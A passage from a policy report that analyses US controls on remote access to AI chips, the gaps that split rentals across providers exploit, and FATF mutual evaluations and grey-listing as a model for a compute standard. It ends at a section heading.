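The rule's wording creates several problems for operators. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that this part of the rule doesn't define "significant volume", although the 12,000,000 TPP threshold is the obvious candidate. Katten warns that the rule's introduction seems to require a licence after 90 days even for recommender systems, which are supposed to fall under the exception. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that companies comment on the threshold and the method of adding up compute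 before the comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

Lawyers also question whether the bureau had the power to make every part of the rule. In 2009 the bureau advised that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology, and it confirmed this view in 2014. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would give the bureau express authority over remote access. Li reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in mid-January 2026.

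The bill had not become law by 18 November, when the law firm WilmerHale published its alert, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The alert notes that the bureau had urged Congress to pass the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the new power. If the current Congress ends in January 2027 without passing the bill, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The bureau's case is stronger for new sales than for chips that data centres already own. Export controls have long depended on what a buyer will do with a product, and a licence condition for a new shipment fits that tradition. A "transfer" is harder to see when a data centre abroad accepts a new customer and no chip moves. The bureau addresses this by defining the change of use as a transfer within the country.

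The bureau also maintains that the phrase "for an entity" in the older rule has covered some remote users since 2023, and it wants companies that broke the rule on this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past arrangements contestable. A data centre that relied on the advice of 2009 and 2014 would have a reasonable complaint, however a court ruled on future sales.

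### Malaysia, the European Union and the United Kingdom

Rules elsewhere have focused more on equipment or AI developers than on the people who rent compute. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Malaysia has also required permits for re-exporting American AI chips since July 2025.

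Together, the two figures could help the authorities find missing chips, but neither identifies a customer. At an assumed 1.3 kilowatts per H100, including the server and cooling, 10,000 busy chips would use about 13 megawatts. If a data centre had imported that many but used only 3 megawatts, the authorities would have reason to ask why.

The EU's AI Act puts its duties on the model's developer. According to Ansari, the extra duties for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations include assessing and reducing risks and reporting serious incidents. The United Kingdom relies on developers to volunteer their models for testing by its AI Security Institute. Ansari finds that the EU, US and UK have all depended on developers' own compute figures, with no independent technical means of verifying them. Checks by compute providers could supply an outside figure, at least for rented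 chips.

### One training run split among fourteen providers

Suppose a developer with its headquarters in China wants to train a model with 10²⁶ operations on rented H100s. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, the job would take:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) ÷ 3,600 ≈ 69 million chip-hours

With 10,500 chips, the run would last about 276 days. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $139 million. If a single data centre outside the United States supplied all the chips, it would provide about 166 million TPP, almost 14 times the threshold.

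The developer instead rents 750 chips from each of fourteen unrelated providers abroad. Each provider supplies 11,874,000 TPP, about 1 per cent below the threshold, and earns about $10 million. Several rules might notice the run:

| Check | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-access rule | 11,874,000 TPP at each provider | Not triggered unless the sites are linked |
| The bureau's reading of the older rule | The developer's share of each provider's compute | Could apply to a provider with fewer than 1,500 H100s |
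| Threshold of 10²⁶ operations, as Egan and Heim might set it | About 7 × 10²⁴ operations at each provider | Not reached |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁶ operations for the whole model | Applies to the developer if it offers the model in the EU |

Even if each provider's ownership check correctly showed that the developer is Chinese, each rental would still be below the threshold, so the new rule would not require the provider to refuse or report it. Early warnings under Egan and Heim's scheme would help only if a provider set one below 7 per cent of the threshold. If the developer came from an unrestricted country and worked for itself, the US rules would not restrict the rental even if it used a single provider.

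The plan works only if the fourteen sites can train one model together. The developer could put a complete copy of the model at each site, train each copy on different text, and regularly average the results. The difficulty is the amount of data the sites must exchange. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁶ operations. At two bytes per parameter, each exchange involves 2 terabytes, which would take 160 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second link.

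If the run has a million steps, each step takes about 24 seconds of computing. The chips would be idle most of the time if the sites exchanged results after every step, but researchers have developed methods that exchange results only every few hundred steps. With an exchange every 500 steps, the sites would compute for 3.3 hours and then wait for just under three minutes, wasting about 1 per cent of the time. The resulting model might be somewhat worse than one trained at a single site.

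Companies are also building faster connections between data centres for ordinary commercial reasons. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* describes work by Google, Cisco and Marvell on networks that spread one workload over several buildings or regions, and the delays that distance still causes. Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*, reports on a service that joins two data centres 83 kilometres apart and offers them to customers as one cluster. Outside the United States, two sites joined this way would almost certainly count as linked.

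The fourteen providers are a harder case. The bureau could argue that a joint training run makes their sites share resources and replicate data as a unified whole, and that the definition includes digital links. The providers could reply that the customer's software linked the fourteen rentals, while their own facilities remained separate and could not balance work among themselves. The providers' reading seems more natural because the definition concerns networks that connect data centres' facilities, but the bureau could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to the rule.

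Even if the sites counted as linked, each supplier or provider would have to seek a licence only if it had "knowledge" of the prohibited use. A provider that knows of only one rental has no obvious reason to suspect thirteen others. The developer also might not need to train a model across several sites. It could split experiments, or the everyday use of a finished model, among providers without linking the sites.

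### What shared reports would add

A financial intelligence unit for compute could add the fourteen rentals together. If every provider had to report customers that rented more than 100 H100s or the equivalent, the unit would receive fourteen reports of 750 chips under one name, for a total of 10,500. To avoid being reported, the developer would have to split the chips among at least 105 providers.

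The unit could then act even though each rental was below the threshold. The remote-access rule lets the bureau tell a company that particular items pose an unacceptable risk of reaching a prohibited data-centre use, and the company then needs a licence for them. At present the bureau would first have to learn of the split from an informant or its own investigation.

A developer could try to get around shared reports by renting through fourteen shell companies. The unit would then need reliable information on beneficial owners, and a compute standard would depend on the same company registers that banks find inadequate. Patterns in the orders might also help, since fourteen new customers that each rent 99 per cent of the permitted amount in the same month look much like a series of cash deposits just under $10,000.

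Technical data could strengthen the suspicion. Ansari notes that providers already record chip-hours, power use and network traffic for billing and fraud detection. In the example, a provider might see its customer send a burst of 2 terabytes to outside addresses every 3.3 hours. Software trained on such data has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative conditions. Accuracy falls when customers spread training over several providers, and nobody has systematically tested the software against people trying to disguise their work.

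Lower reporting thresholds also cover more innocent customers. At $2 per chip-hour, 100 H100s cost about $144,000 a month, which many start-ups and university consortia can afford. A unit that received a report on each of them could develop the same kind of backlog as financial intelligence units. It could reduce the load by requiring a short automatic report of the customer's owner and chip-hours, and asking for a full explanation only when the combined total was large.

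The reports should go to a public body, since providers would otherwise learn what their competitors' customers were buying. If the fourteen providers were in fourteen countries, each national unit would see only one modest order. The units would have to exchange reports in time to act before a 276-day run ended, and all fourteen countries would have to collect comparable data. This is probably the best argument for an international standard on compute, because even a country with excellent customer checks could not detect on its own that an order had been split.

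### Chips that no provider supplies

Provider checks do not cover developers that own their chips. Ansari identifies this and the difficulty of combining records from several providers as the main gaps in billing records. The remote-access rule reduces the first gap abroad because it starts with the sale of the chip. A Chinese company that buys the chips directly needs a licence under the older controls, and a data centre that buys them must explain whom it will serve. Neither check covers what a lawful owner later trains for itself.

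Power use can reveal a large private site. In 2025 the bureau advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, and 10,500 H100s at one location would need about 14 megawatts. If the chips were split among fourteen sites, each site would need about 1 megawatt, below the 10-megawatt threshold. Ansari adds that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or other heavy computing, and that no published study reports how often false alarms occur.

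A more ambitious idea is to have the chip count its own operations. The H100 already has performance counters, but its makers designed them for debugging, and an owner could interfere with them through the chip's firmware. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop tamper-resistant versions. Getting enough of the new chips into use would take another four years.

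For the next several years, a compute standard would therefore have to rely on purchase records and declarations to cover private owners. An owner whose chips exceed a set amount of total processing performance (TPP) could register them and keep the same usage records as a provider. An inspector could compare the number of chips with invoices and power bills. But nobody outside the company would have checked the purpose of its training runs, and a company that wanted to hide a run could leave it out of the records because it keeps them itself.

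### Resellers and encrypted workloads

If a data centre rents 5,000 chips to a reseller with twenty customers, it can verify the reseller's owners without learning who those customers are. The remote-access rule covers indirect access, so the data centre cannot rely on the reseller's address alone. Katten lists an "opaque reseller or broker arrangement" among the situations that can trigger the licence requirement.

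Katten recommends contracts that forbid resale, forbid use by restricted companies, and let the supplier audit the customer and suspend its access. A data centre that wants to keep resellers as customers could require them to disclose their own customers. If it relies on a reseller's checks instead, it should remain responsible for any mistakes, as banks do under Recommendation 17. Relying on a compute reseller is riskier because it often has no regulator.

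Encryption also limits what providers can check. Some recent AI chips can keep a customer's code and data encrypted during processing, so that even the provider's staff cannot read them. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to want this. The provider can still check who pays and how many chips they use, but it cannot confirm what the chips are doing.

A provider could not prove from its billing records that a customer met the recommender exception, which requires that computing power be used "exclusively" for recommendations. A Chinese retailer could rent 2,000 H100s to rank products, then use them at night to train a language model, and its bill would be the same. Power and traffic data might suggest a change in the work, but would not appear in those records. A threshold based on identity and quantity is less precise than a rule about purpose, but a provider can apply it without reading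 its customers' data.

### Costs for small firms and researchers

The remote-access rule's high threshold only partly achieves its aim of sparing small customers from checks. A data centre must know who owns a customer before it can tell whether the customer's chips count towards the total, so it must also establish who owns customers that rent far fewer than 758 H100s.

Checks have a fixed cost, which makes up a larger share of the price of a small order. If an ownership check costs $500, it adds about 9 per cent to the price of renting 16 H100s for a week at $2 per chip-hour. For one of the $10 million rentals in the split-order example, the cost is negligible. Small data centres also have to buy screening software and legal advice, the cost of which a large cloud company can spread over thousands of customers.

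Some providers may find it cheaper to refuse any customer with a Chinese connection. The rule does not require this. Its threshold applies to companies, so a Chinese doctoral student using a German university's account does not count as a restricted company. But Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the rule as covering entities that people in China own or control, which is looser than the wording of the licence requirement. A cautious compliance officer could easily make the same simplification and turn away a start-up because of one founder's nationality.

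Egan and Heim's threshold would avoid much of this, because a provider would count chip-hours first and ask detailed questions only of the few customers who approached the threshold. However, providers would learn less about customers who divide their work. As a workable compromise, providers could keep a basic identity record for every business customer using more than perhaps 100 chips, and check ownership and purpose only when the combined reports showed much larger use. A university group that rented 64 chips for a month would then fill in no extra forms.

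## Mutual evaluation of states by their peers

A country that checks its own compute providers well still depends on how carefully other countries check theirs. Finance has the same problem, and the FATF deals with it through mutual evaluation, its peer review of each country's laws and results.

The FATF is now in its fifth round of evaluations. The round follows a six-year cycle, shorter than before, and countries have three years after an evaluation to fix the problems assessors found (FATF, 2022). The FATF adopted the first two reports, on Belgium and Malaysia, in October 2025 (FATF, 2025). By the end of October 2026 it had adopted seven more, on Austria, Italy, Singapore, Canada, Türkiye, Mexico and the United States. According to The Tribune, it planned to publish the reports on Mexico and the United States in December 2026, after a final check for quality and consistency.

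The FATF has finished nine reports in four plenaries. At that rate it would finish about 40 by June 2031, when the round ends, which is just enough to cover its 38 member jurisdictions. The report on Singapore is useful to follow because Singapore is a major financial centre that also hosts large data centres.

### How assessors evaluated Singapore

The FATF's (2024) procedures for the round put the burden of proof on the country. Seven months before the assessors visit, the government must send them an account of the criminal risks it faces and any changes to its laws. Three months later it sends evidence of results, such as statistics and case studies. The assessors normally re-examine a Recommendation only if the country's rules or the standard have changed since the last evaluation, and otherwise carry over the old analysis.

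The FATF also asks other governments how well the country has cooperated with them. A minority of Singapore's partners reported bureaucratic delays.

The FATF's president normally confirms the assessment team at least seven months before the visit. The team usually has five or six assessors, including at least one expert each in law, finance and law enforcement, and most come from other FATF members. Assessors must pass a training course and declare any conflict of interest. Singapore belongs to both the FATF and the regional body for the Asia-Pacific, so the two bodies evaluated it jointly. In a joint evaluation, the FATF generally provides three assessors and the regional body provides one or two.

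Six months before the visit, the team drafts a note on which areas deserve more or less attention. It tries to agree on the note with the country but makes the final decision itself. An evaluation of a shipping hub can therefore focus on different risks than one of a country with many casinos.

The visit to Singapore ended on 18 July 2025. Visits usually last 13 to 16 working days, including nine or ten days of meetings with ministries, police, supervisors and private firms. Assessors can ask to meet firms without a government official in the room. Only laws in force by the end of the visit count towards the grades.

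At least 29 weeks then pass before the plenary debate. The team writes a first draft in about five weeks, the country has four weeks to respond, and the team takes another four weeks to revise the draft. Three reviewers from outside the team then have three weeks to look for misread standards and grades that are inconsistent with earlier reports, but they cannot change the report themselves. At least nine weeks before the plenary, the team and the country meet to settle as many disputes as they can.

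According to the FATF (2026), the plenary adopted Singapore's report in Mexico City in February 2026. The plenary debate on a report takes three or four hours and usually covers about five disputed points. The plenary can change a report only by consensus, which gives the assessors' draft a strong advantage.

After a report is adopted, members and the other bodies involved have two weeks to report serious problems of quality or consistency. Unless at least two of them raise the same concern, the FATF normally publishes the report within six weeks of adoption. The FATF published Singapore's report on 6 May 2026, almost 12 weeks after adoption.

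Singapore then had three years to carry out a list of key recommended actions, such as making complex ownership structures more transparent. It went into regular follow-up, the lightest kind, in which a country reports on its own progress. Singapore's report is due in 2029. Experts check any claim that a country's laws deserve a better grade, but they do not normally analyse its claims about results, and the FATF does not publish that part of the self-assessment.

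A country with worse grades goes into enhanced follow-up, in which experts analyse its progress on every key action. One low grade for effectiveness or six moderate grades are enough to put it there. If the country does not carry out its actions in time, the FATF sends a high-level mission to its ministers, and it can later issue a critical public statement or suspend the country's membership. Countries with the weakest systems go to a separate review that can lead to grey-listing.

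### Separate grades for laws and results

Assessors grade a country's technical compliance with each Recommendation, which means whether the required laws and powers exist. They divide the Recommendation into criteria, decide how far the country meets each one, and weigh the gaps by importance. They also grade effectiveness for 11 immediate outcomes, which range from supervising banks to recovering criminal assets. The FATF (2013) places the emphasis of any assessment on effectiveness.

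The FATF's *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026) contains 51 grades in all:

| Technical compliance | Singapore | Effectiveness | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant: no shortcomings | 24 | High: minor improvements needed | 0 |
| Largely compliant: minor shortcomings | 14 | Substantial: moderate improvements needed | 7 |
| Partially compliant: moderate shortcomings | 2 | Moderate: major improvements needed | 4 |
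| Non-compliant: major shortcomings | 0 | Low: fundamental improvements needed | 0 |

Singapore reached one of the top two grades on 95 per cent of the Recommendations but on only 64 per cent of the outcomes. The second-best grade for effectiveness allows larger faults than the second-best grade for laws, so the wording of the scales does not explain the lower share for outcomes.

The assessors graded Singapore's money laundering offence fully compliant, but gave its investigations and prosecutions only a moderate grade. Singapore had opened more than 11,000 investigations in five years, over 80 per cent of them after victims complained of online fraud. According to the FATF's summary of the findings, *Singapore's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2026), 82 per cent of prosecutions ended in conviction. But most of the penalties fell on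 low-level money mules, people who let criminals use their bank accounts. Singapore had pursued far fewer cases of corruption, tax crime or laundering through trade, although the assessors considered these serious risks.

Singapore Law Watch reports that Singapore's grade for sanctions against proliferation financing fell from substantial in 2016 to moderate in 2026. One weakness involved private companies that represent foreign ship registries. Their staff knew little about their duties under the sanctions on North Korea, and some of the companies have offices inside embassies, which may give them diplomatic immunity.

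Singapore's Ministry of Finance said in *Singapore has a robust framework for combatting financial crime* (2026) that the report strongly affirmed the country's system. In summing up the same report, the assessors praised Singapore's coordination but wrote that the system "must be sharper in producing demonstrable and consistent risk-based results".

### The gap in other countries

In an April 2022 review, the FATF reported that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and institutions under its Recommendations, up from 36 per cent in 2012. Results were much weaker. On company ownership, for example, 52 per cent of the assessed countries had the necessary laws, but only 9 per cent achieved the intended result. JD Supra, a legal news site, lists other problems from the review, including poor awareness of risk outside the financial sector.

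The October 2026 figure for the least developed countries is worse still, with assessors grading effectiveness low for 84 per cent of outcomes. At that rate, a country graded on 11 outcomes would receive about nine low grades, and six are enough to meet the criteria for the review that can lead to listing.

A low grade means that a country did little to achieve the outcome or could not show that it had, not that it launders a lot of money. The government bears the burden of proof, so a police force that investigates financial crime but keeps poor records may look much like one that does nothing.

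### Whether the grades measure success

Terence Halliday, Michael Levi and Peter Reuter argued in *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money* (2014) and in later work that mutual evaluations were not evaluations in the social-science sense. A normal policy evaluation would measure how far the rules had reduced laundering or the crimes behind it, and at what cost. Assessors mostly looked at activity, such as suspicious transaction reports and convictions, and made little systematic use of data.

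The FATF responded with its revised methodology of 2022, which gives more weight to results and to each country's main risks. Singapore's moderate grade for investigations suggests that this has had some effect, since the assessors considered the kind of offender involved and not just the large number of cases.

The grade for financial supervision is less reassuring. Checks on firms' controls make up almost all of the work of Singapore's main supervisor, but Singapore did not keep complete statistics on their scope or findings. The assessors relied on case studies Singapore supplied and graded the outcome "substantial". Their key findings contain no estimate of how much money laundering the system prevents.

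In fairness to the assessors, any such estimate would be little better than a guess. An effectiveness grade is therefore an informed opinion about whether officials are doing sensible things rather than a measurement of crime.

### Consistency and secrecy

Assessment teams differ in their judgments. RUSI's *Opening the Door* contrasts Singapore, which received no high grade for effectiveness, with Latvia, which received five. The grades alone don't show whether Latvia has a better system for the risks it faces or had more generous assessors.

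The FATF tries to keep teams consistent through common training, outside reviewers and the plenary debate. These checks catch obvious anomalies, but the FATF's procedures do not include the simplest test, which would be to give two teams the same evidence and see how often their grades agree. The plenary can change a report only by consensus, which makes it harder for a country's friends to get its grade raised but also lets an unusually strict or lenient grade stand if only some members object.

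The FATF keeps drafts, submissions and internal discussions confidential, so outsiders cannot judge its evaluations of countries well. Defenders of this secrecy usually argue that it lets officials speak frankly. RUSI sees no evidence that secrecy has improved the evaluations, and points out that the United Kingdom had the best results of any country in 2018 but remained attractive to illicit money. RUSI has an interest in greater openness because it runs a group of outside experts that is preparing evidence for the next British evaluation.

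That evaluation will test a more open approach. In June 2026 the FATF's secretariat trained researchers and civil-society groups in London on submitting evidence to the assessors, which it had never done before. The assessors plan to visit in June 2027, and the plenary should consider their report in 2028. Independent researchers could supply evidence that governments rarely collect about themselves, such as the results of undercover approaches to company-formation agents. Under the current rules, the researchers will still not see the drafts or attend the debate.

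### The burden on poor states

The FATF describes an evaluation as "a complex and time-consuming process" in a handout on the current round. A government must provide legal texts, statistics and case studies, make staff available for interviews, and comment on several drafts within weeks. In a small administration, the only staff who can investigate a suspicious payment may be the same ones who answer the assessors' questions.

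The FATF lets assessors pay less attention to minor risks, and it generally gives a least developed country that enters the review for weak systems two years instead of one to improve before it must report. The October 2026 plenary agreed to give such countries more support, in proportion to their risks, without lowering the standards.

More support may produce better laws and records, but it does not quickly produce experienced prosecutors. It also does not settle whether a country with a handful of banks should assign its few specialists to all 11 outcomes. The argument for including every country is that criminals will move to any country left out. This argument is weaker where a country's financial sector is too small to handle large sums without attracting attention.

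### What a compute evaluation would grade

A compute evaluation could also grade laws and results separately. For the laws, assessors would check that the state had a compute-supply offence, licensed large data centres, required providers to identify their customers and keep records, and gave a supervisor power to inspect and punish providers. They would also check that an authority could combine reports from different providers and share them abroad. Lawyers could check most of this from documents.

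Results need other evidence, and each kind has its own weakness:

| Outcome | Evidence | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The authorities know where large numbers of advanced chips are | Customs records compared with data-centre inventories | Smuggled chips may appear in neither |
| Providers know who their large customers are | Random samples of customer files, and test orders | Real evaders may prepare better papers than testers |
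| Providers refuse or report prohibited customers | Numbers of refusals and reports | A low number may reflect honest customers or careless checks |
| The authorities notice split orders | Test orders placed with several providers | Staff may learn that a test is under way |
| Offenders face punishment | Investigations, prosecutions and penalties | A small state may have no offenders in a given period |
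| The state helps foreign authorities in time | Response times and the views of other states | Partners may stop asking a slow state |

The number of prosecutions would probably be the least useful figure. Singapore prosecuted 22 people and eight companies for breaking sanctions on North Korea and other export controls, and the assessors still found major weaknesses. Most states would have far fewer compute cases, so one or two prosecutions could completely change how well a state appears to enforce its rules.

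Assessors should also look for businesses that the law fails to cover. Singapore's ship registries were a serious gap even though its banks understood the sanctions fairly well. For compute, resellers that own no data centre could be a similar gap.

### Chip counts and test orders

Chips are easier to count than laundered money. Suppose a country's customs records show imports of 120,000 H100s, and owners have since re-exported 15,000 and scrapped 5,000. The country should have 100,000 left, but its data centres declare only 92,000.

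If each missing chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 8,000 of them could complete about 10²⁶ operations in a year, enough for the large training run in the fourteen-provider example. Assessors should therefore grade the number of missing chips as well as the percentage, because a discrepancy of 8 per cent might look like poor bookkeeping on its own. The disclosures of chip imports and power use that Malaysia announced in November 2026 would provide part of the data.

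Assessors need to sample customer files. If they drew 300 at random and the provider had identified the owner correctly in every one, they could be about 95 per cent confident that the true error rate was below 1 per cent. That would be good evidence of ordinary care, but it would not show that the provider had no prohibited customers. A provider with 1,000 customers could still have several, and one may be enough to cause harm.

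Test orders would address the complaint by Halliday, Levi and Reuter more directly. A compute body could adapt the method of *Global Shell Games* and have testers pose as newly formed companies that want to rent several hundred chips. If 20 of 200 providers offered access without identifying the buyer, the failure rate would be 10 per cent, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. The body could repeat the test a few years later to see whether the rate had fallen.

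Such tests would work best across many countries at once, since a single country may have only a dozen suitable providers. Governments would have to authorise the tests in advance, and testers would have to cancel their orders before taking up capacity that a real customer needed. They would also have to keep the identities of the false companies from the officials under evaluation.

### Who would do the assessing

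A team evaluating a state's compute rules would need an export-control lawyer, a customs or criminal investigator, someone who understands company ownership, a data-centre engineer and someone who has trained large models. Bank supervisors and financial police could fill some of these roles. Engineers with the right experience mostly work for AI and cloud companies, although government bodies such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute also employ some.

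A compute body would need a manageable number of assessors. If it evaluated 20 states with most of the world's advanced chips every three years, using a team of six for each, it would have to fill about 40 places a year. The FATF obliges members to provide staff under a set formula and will charge those that have not contributed enough by the end of the round of evaluations. A compute body could copy this rule, but it should not let current employees of cloud companies inspect their competitors' customer files.

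Security would be harder to arrange than staffing. The FATF's procedures already call for the host country to guard against listening devices, even though a financial evaluation deals largely with laws, statistics and cases. A list of where a country keeps its most powerful computers would be much more sensitive, particularly if the assessors came from a rival state. The host could let the assessors choose sites at random, count the chips there and take away only the totals.

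Governments would almost certainly exclude military sites from evaluation. A state could then record civilian chips as being at military sites, so assessors would need at least a declared total of chips at the excluded sites to compare with sales records. Some governments would refuse to declare one. Assessors could still grade such a state's checks on commercial providers, but they could not reliably grade how well it knows where the chips are.

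### Evaluation when thresholds keep changing

The FATF's calendar is too slow for a standard that depends on a fixed amount of compute. The FATF dates Singapore's previous evaluation to June 2016, almost ten years before the new report. Even under the faster cycle, assessors apply the standards that exist when the country's first submission is due. For a plenary in February 2026, the submission was due on 1 November 2024, 18 months before Singapore's grades became public.

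If training compute grew 4.4-fold a year, as the growth figure in Egan and Heim suggests, it would grow about ninefold in those 18 months and more than 7,000-fold over a six-year cycle. Assessors could then correctly grade a state as compliant with a threshold that no longer separated large training runs from ordinary ones.

Assessors could instead grade how quickly a state applies a new threshold. If the law let a regulator change the threshold by public notice, they could check how long the last change took to reach providers and whether providers then reported the right customers. An evaluation of customer and usage records would also remain useful longer than one tied to a particular threshold.

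States could report chip inventories and combined customer figures every year and undergo a full evaluation every three years. The FATF already has ways to act between evaluations. Any member with direct knowledge of serious problems in a country can nominate that country for review, and the targeted review of virtual assets should produce its first results about eight months after the plenary agreed to it. A narrow review after a large unexplained loss of chips could be at least as quick.

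States with hardly any advanced chips would not need a full evaluation. They could make a short annual declaration, which other states would compare with sellers' records. Imports above a set amount, perhaps the 12,000,000 TPP of the US remote-access rule, would trigger an evaluation. This would spare most of the least developed countries the burden that the FATF's system places on them. But chips can arrive before assessors do, so a state would need to require customer checks by law before it accepted its first large shipment.

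## Grey-listing, black-listing and market pressure

A poor evaluation can put a country on one of the FATF's two public lists, which banks around the world use to judge risk. Grey-listed countries have agreed to a reform plan, while the FATF calls on other states to take precautions against black-listed ones. FATF's *High risk and other monitored jurisdictions* states openly that the lists are meant to press countries to reform. Governments want to keep their country's place in the world economy, so the prospect of a listing may be enough to make them act.

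### The list of 2000 and what replaced it

The FATF's first list, published in June 2000, named 15 "non-cooperative countries and territories", including the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Israel, Liechtenstein, Nauru, Panama and Russia. The FATF had judged them against 25 criteria, such as whether they allowed anonymous accounts and answered foreign requests for information. By the end of 2001 it had reviewed 47 jurisdictions and listed 23, none of which was a member at the time.

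The FATF asked its members' banks to take special care with business from the listed places, and called for countermeasures against only three of them: Nauru, Ukraine and Myanmar. Nauru had licensed about 400 banks that existed there only on paper, and it eventually closed that business down. Myanmar was the last to leave the list, in October 2006.

Small states resented a list that rich countries had drawn up under their own rules. In 2002, the IMF and the World Bank began a trial of assessing countries against the FATF standards, and the FATF agreed to hold no new round of listing during the trial. The present listing process began in 2007, and the FATF strengthened it in 2009. It relies mainly on mutual evaluations, which apply the same standards to members and non-members.

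### How a country gets onto the grey list

Under the October 2024 text of the procedures, which the FATF amended again in June 2026, any one of four evaluation results sends a country to review:

- at least 15 of its 40 grades for laws are in the bottom two categories
- at least three of those poor grades are for the Recommendations on the money-laundering offence, the terrorist-financing offence, terrorist asset freezes, customer checks, record-keeping and suspicious transaction reports
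- at least nine of its 11 grades for effectiveness are moderate or low, and at least two of them are low
- at least six of its grades for effectiveness are low

Singapore had two poor grades for its laws and no low grades for effectiveness, so it was far from these limits. A country can also enter review if another government nominates it, if it doesn't belong to any FATF body, or if it doesn't allow its evaluation to be published on time.

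The FATF then sorts countries by their importance to the financial system. It actively reviews its own members, high-income countries with more than two banks, and countries with more than $10 billion of broad money, which is roughly cash plus bank deposits. The rest go into a pool, and the reviewers can select any country there that worries them. The threshold for poor grades on laws is now 15, down from 20 in the previous round, but the size threshold has risen from $5 billion. The FATF (2024) expected its changes to halve the number of low-capacity countries that it lists.

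According to the announcement, the FATF would actively review a least developed country only if members agreed that it posed a significant risk. But under the FATF procedures, a country above the $10 billion threshold goes into active review unless the reviewers agree that the risk is not significant, so one unconvinced government can keep it there.

A country in active review normally has a year to fix its problems before the FATF publicly names it. Grey-listing therefore rarely surprises the authorities (Basel Institute on Governance, 2025). If too much remains undone, a regional group of reviewers writes an action plan with deadlines in consultation with the country, the country's leaders commit to the plan, and the FATF adds the country to the grey list (FATF, 2025).

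Grey-listing can take well over a year. Based on the dates in the grey-list statement of June 2026, Papua New Guinea joined the list 17 months after its evaluation report was adopted, Bosnia and Herzegovina after 18 months, Iraq after 19 and Kuwait after 20.

### How a country leaves

A listed country reports regularly to its regional group. When the group considers the plan complete, at least five reviewers visit for about two days to check that the reforms are working and that ministers intend to keep them. On 30 October 2026 the FATF removed four countries after such visits and added none:

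| Country | Joined the grey list | Time on the list | Improvement that the FATF's president cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | October 2022 | 4 years | Investigation of terrorist financing |
| Bulgaria | October 2023 | 3 years | Company transparency and money-laundering investigations |
| Monaco | June 2024 | 2 years 4 months | Seizure of suspected criminal property |
| Côte d'Ivoire | October 2024 | 2 years | International cooperation |

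Other countries stay much longer. Haiti has been on the list since June 2021, and all its deadlines have passed. The FATF (2026) acknowledged the country's security crisis but kept it on the list.

If the regional group agrees on a proposal, the plenary can change it only by consensus. If neither the group nor the plenary can agree, the country's status stays the same. A divided membership can therefore keep a reformed country on the grey list or protect a country that has done very little from tougher treatment.

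### What the FATF asks of other states

For grey-listed countries, the FATF asks other states only to take its findings into account when they assess risk. It does not call for enhanced checks, and it says its standards do not involve cutting off whole classes of customers.

The black list has consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar since October 2022. For Myanmar, the FATF asks states to have their banks apply enhanced checks in proportion to the risk. For North Korea and Iran, it calls for countermeasures (FATF, *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action*, 2026). It tells states to close North Korean bank branches in their territory and end correspondent banking with North Korean banks. It also tells them to stop their banks from opening branches in Iran or starting new correspondent relationships with Iranian banks.

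Ratifying treaties has not been enough to get Iran off the black list. Iran told the FATF in January 2026 that it had ratified the UN conventions on organised crime and terrorist financing, but the FATF judged its reservations too broad. Iranian law also exempts groups "attempting to end foreign occupation, colonialism and racism" from the terrorist-financing offence. Iran has still not completed most of its 2016 action plan, which expired in January 2018.

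Vietnam is the grey-listed country closest to tougher treatment. It left FATF monitoring in February 2014. When the FATF listed it again in June 2023, the government committed to a two-year plan, according to VietnamPlus' *Drastic measures needed to remove Vietnam from money laundering grey list*. By October 2025 it had completed one of the plan's 17 actions and made no progress on five, according to a central-bank report quoted in VietnamPlus' *Deputy PM urges stronger measures to prevent money laundering on real estate*. The government adopted a new national plan in June 2026 (Vietnam Law Magazine's *Vietnam adopts action plan to combat money laundering, terrorist financing* (2026)). That October, the FATF expressed significant concern and said it would consider next steps if it saw no tangible improvement by February 2027.

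The FATF has warned Myanmar several times that it would consider countermeasures if there was no further progress by a set date. In a notice that Hong Kong's Security Bureau (2026) circulated in May, the deadline was June. In June the FATF moved it to October, and in October it moved it to February 2027. The FATF recorded some progress, including more seizures of criminal property, so it had grounds to wait. But after two postponements in one year, a government may reasonably expect another.

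### Why a listing is expensive

Most of the cost of grey-listing comes from what banks do without any order from the FATF. Suppose a New York bank earns $60,000 a year from the account of a small bank abroad and spends $25,000 on checking it. When the small bank's country is grey-listed, the New York bank's compliance staff want more documents and closer monitoring, which raises the cost of checking to $55,000 and cuts the yearly profit from $35,000 to $5,000. The New York bank can raise its fees or close the account, and after penalties like the $3 billion that TD Bank agreed to pay, closing it may look prudent.

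The law adds more to this pressure in some places than in others. In the United States, a grey-listing does not by itself require enhanced checks on every customer linked to the country, according to an article in the National Law Review (2026). India's central bank has told its banks that the FATF's advisories do not rule out legitimate trade with listed countries, according to Business Standard's *FATF takes four countries off grey list, retains Myanmar on high-risk list* (2026). The European Union, by contrast, normally adds grey-listed countries to its own high-risk list, and European banks must then apply enhanced checks by law.

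### Evidence that listing changes laws

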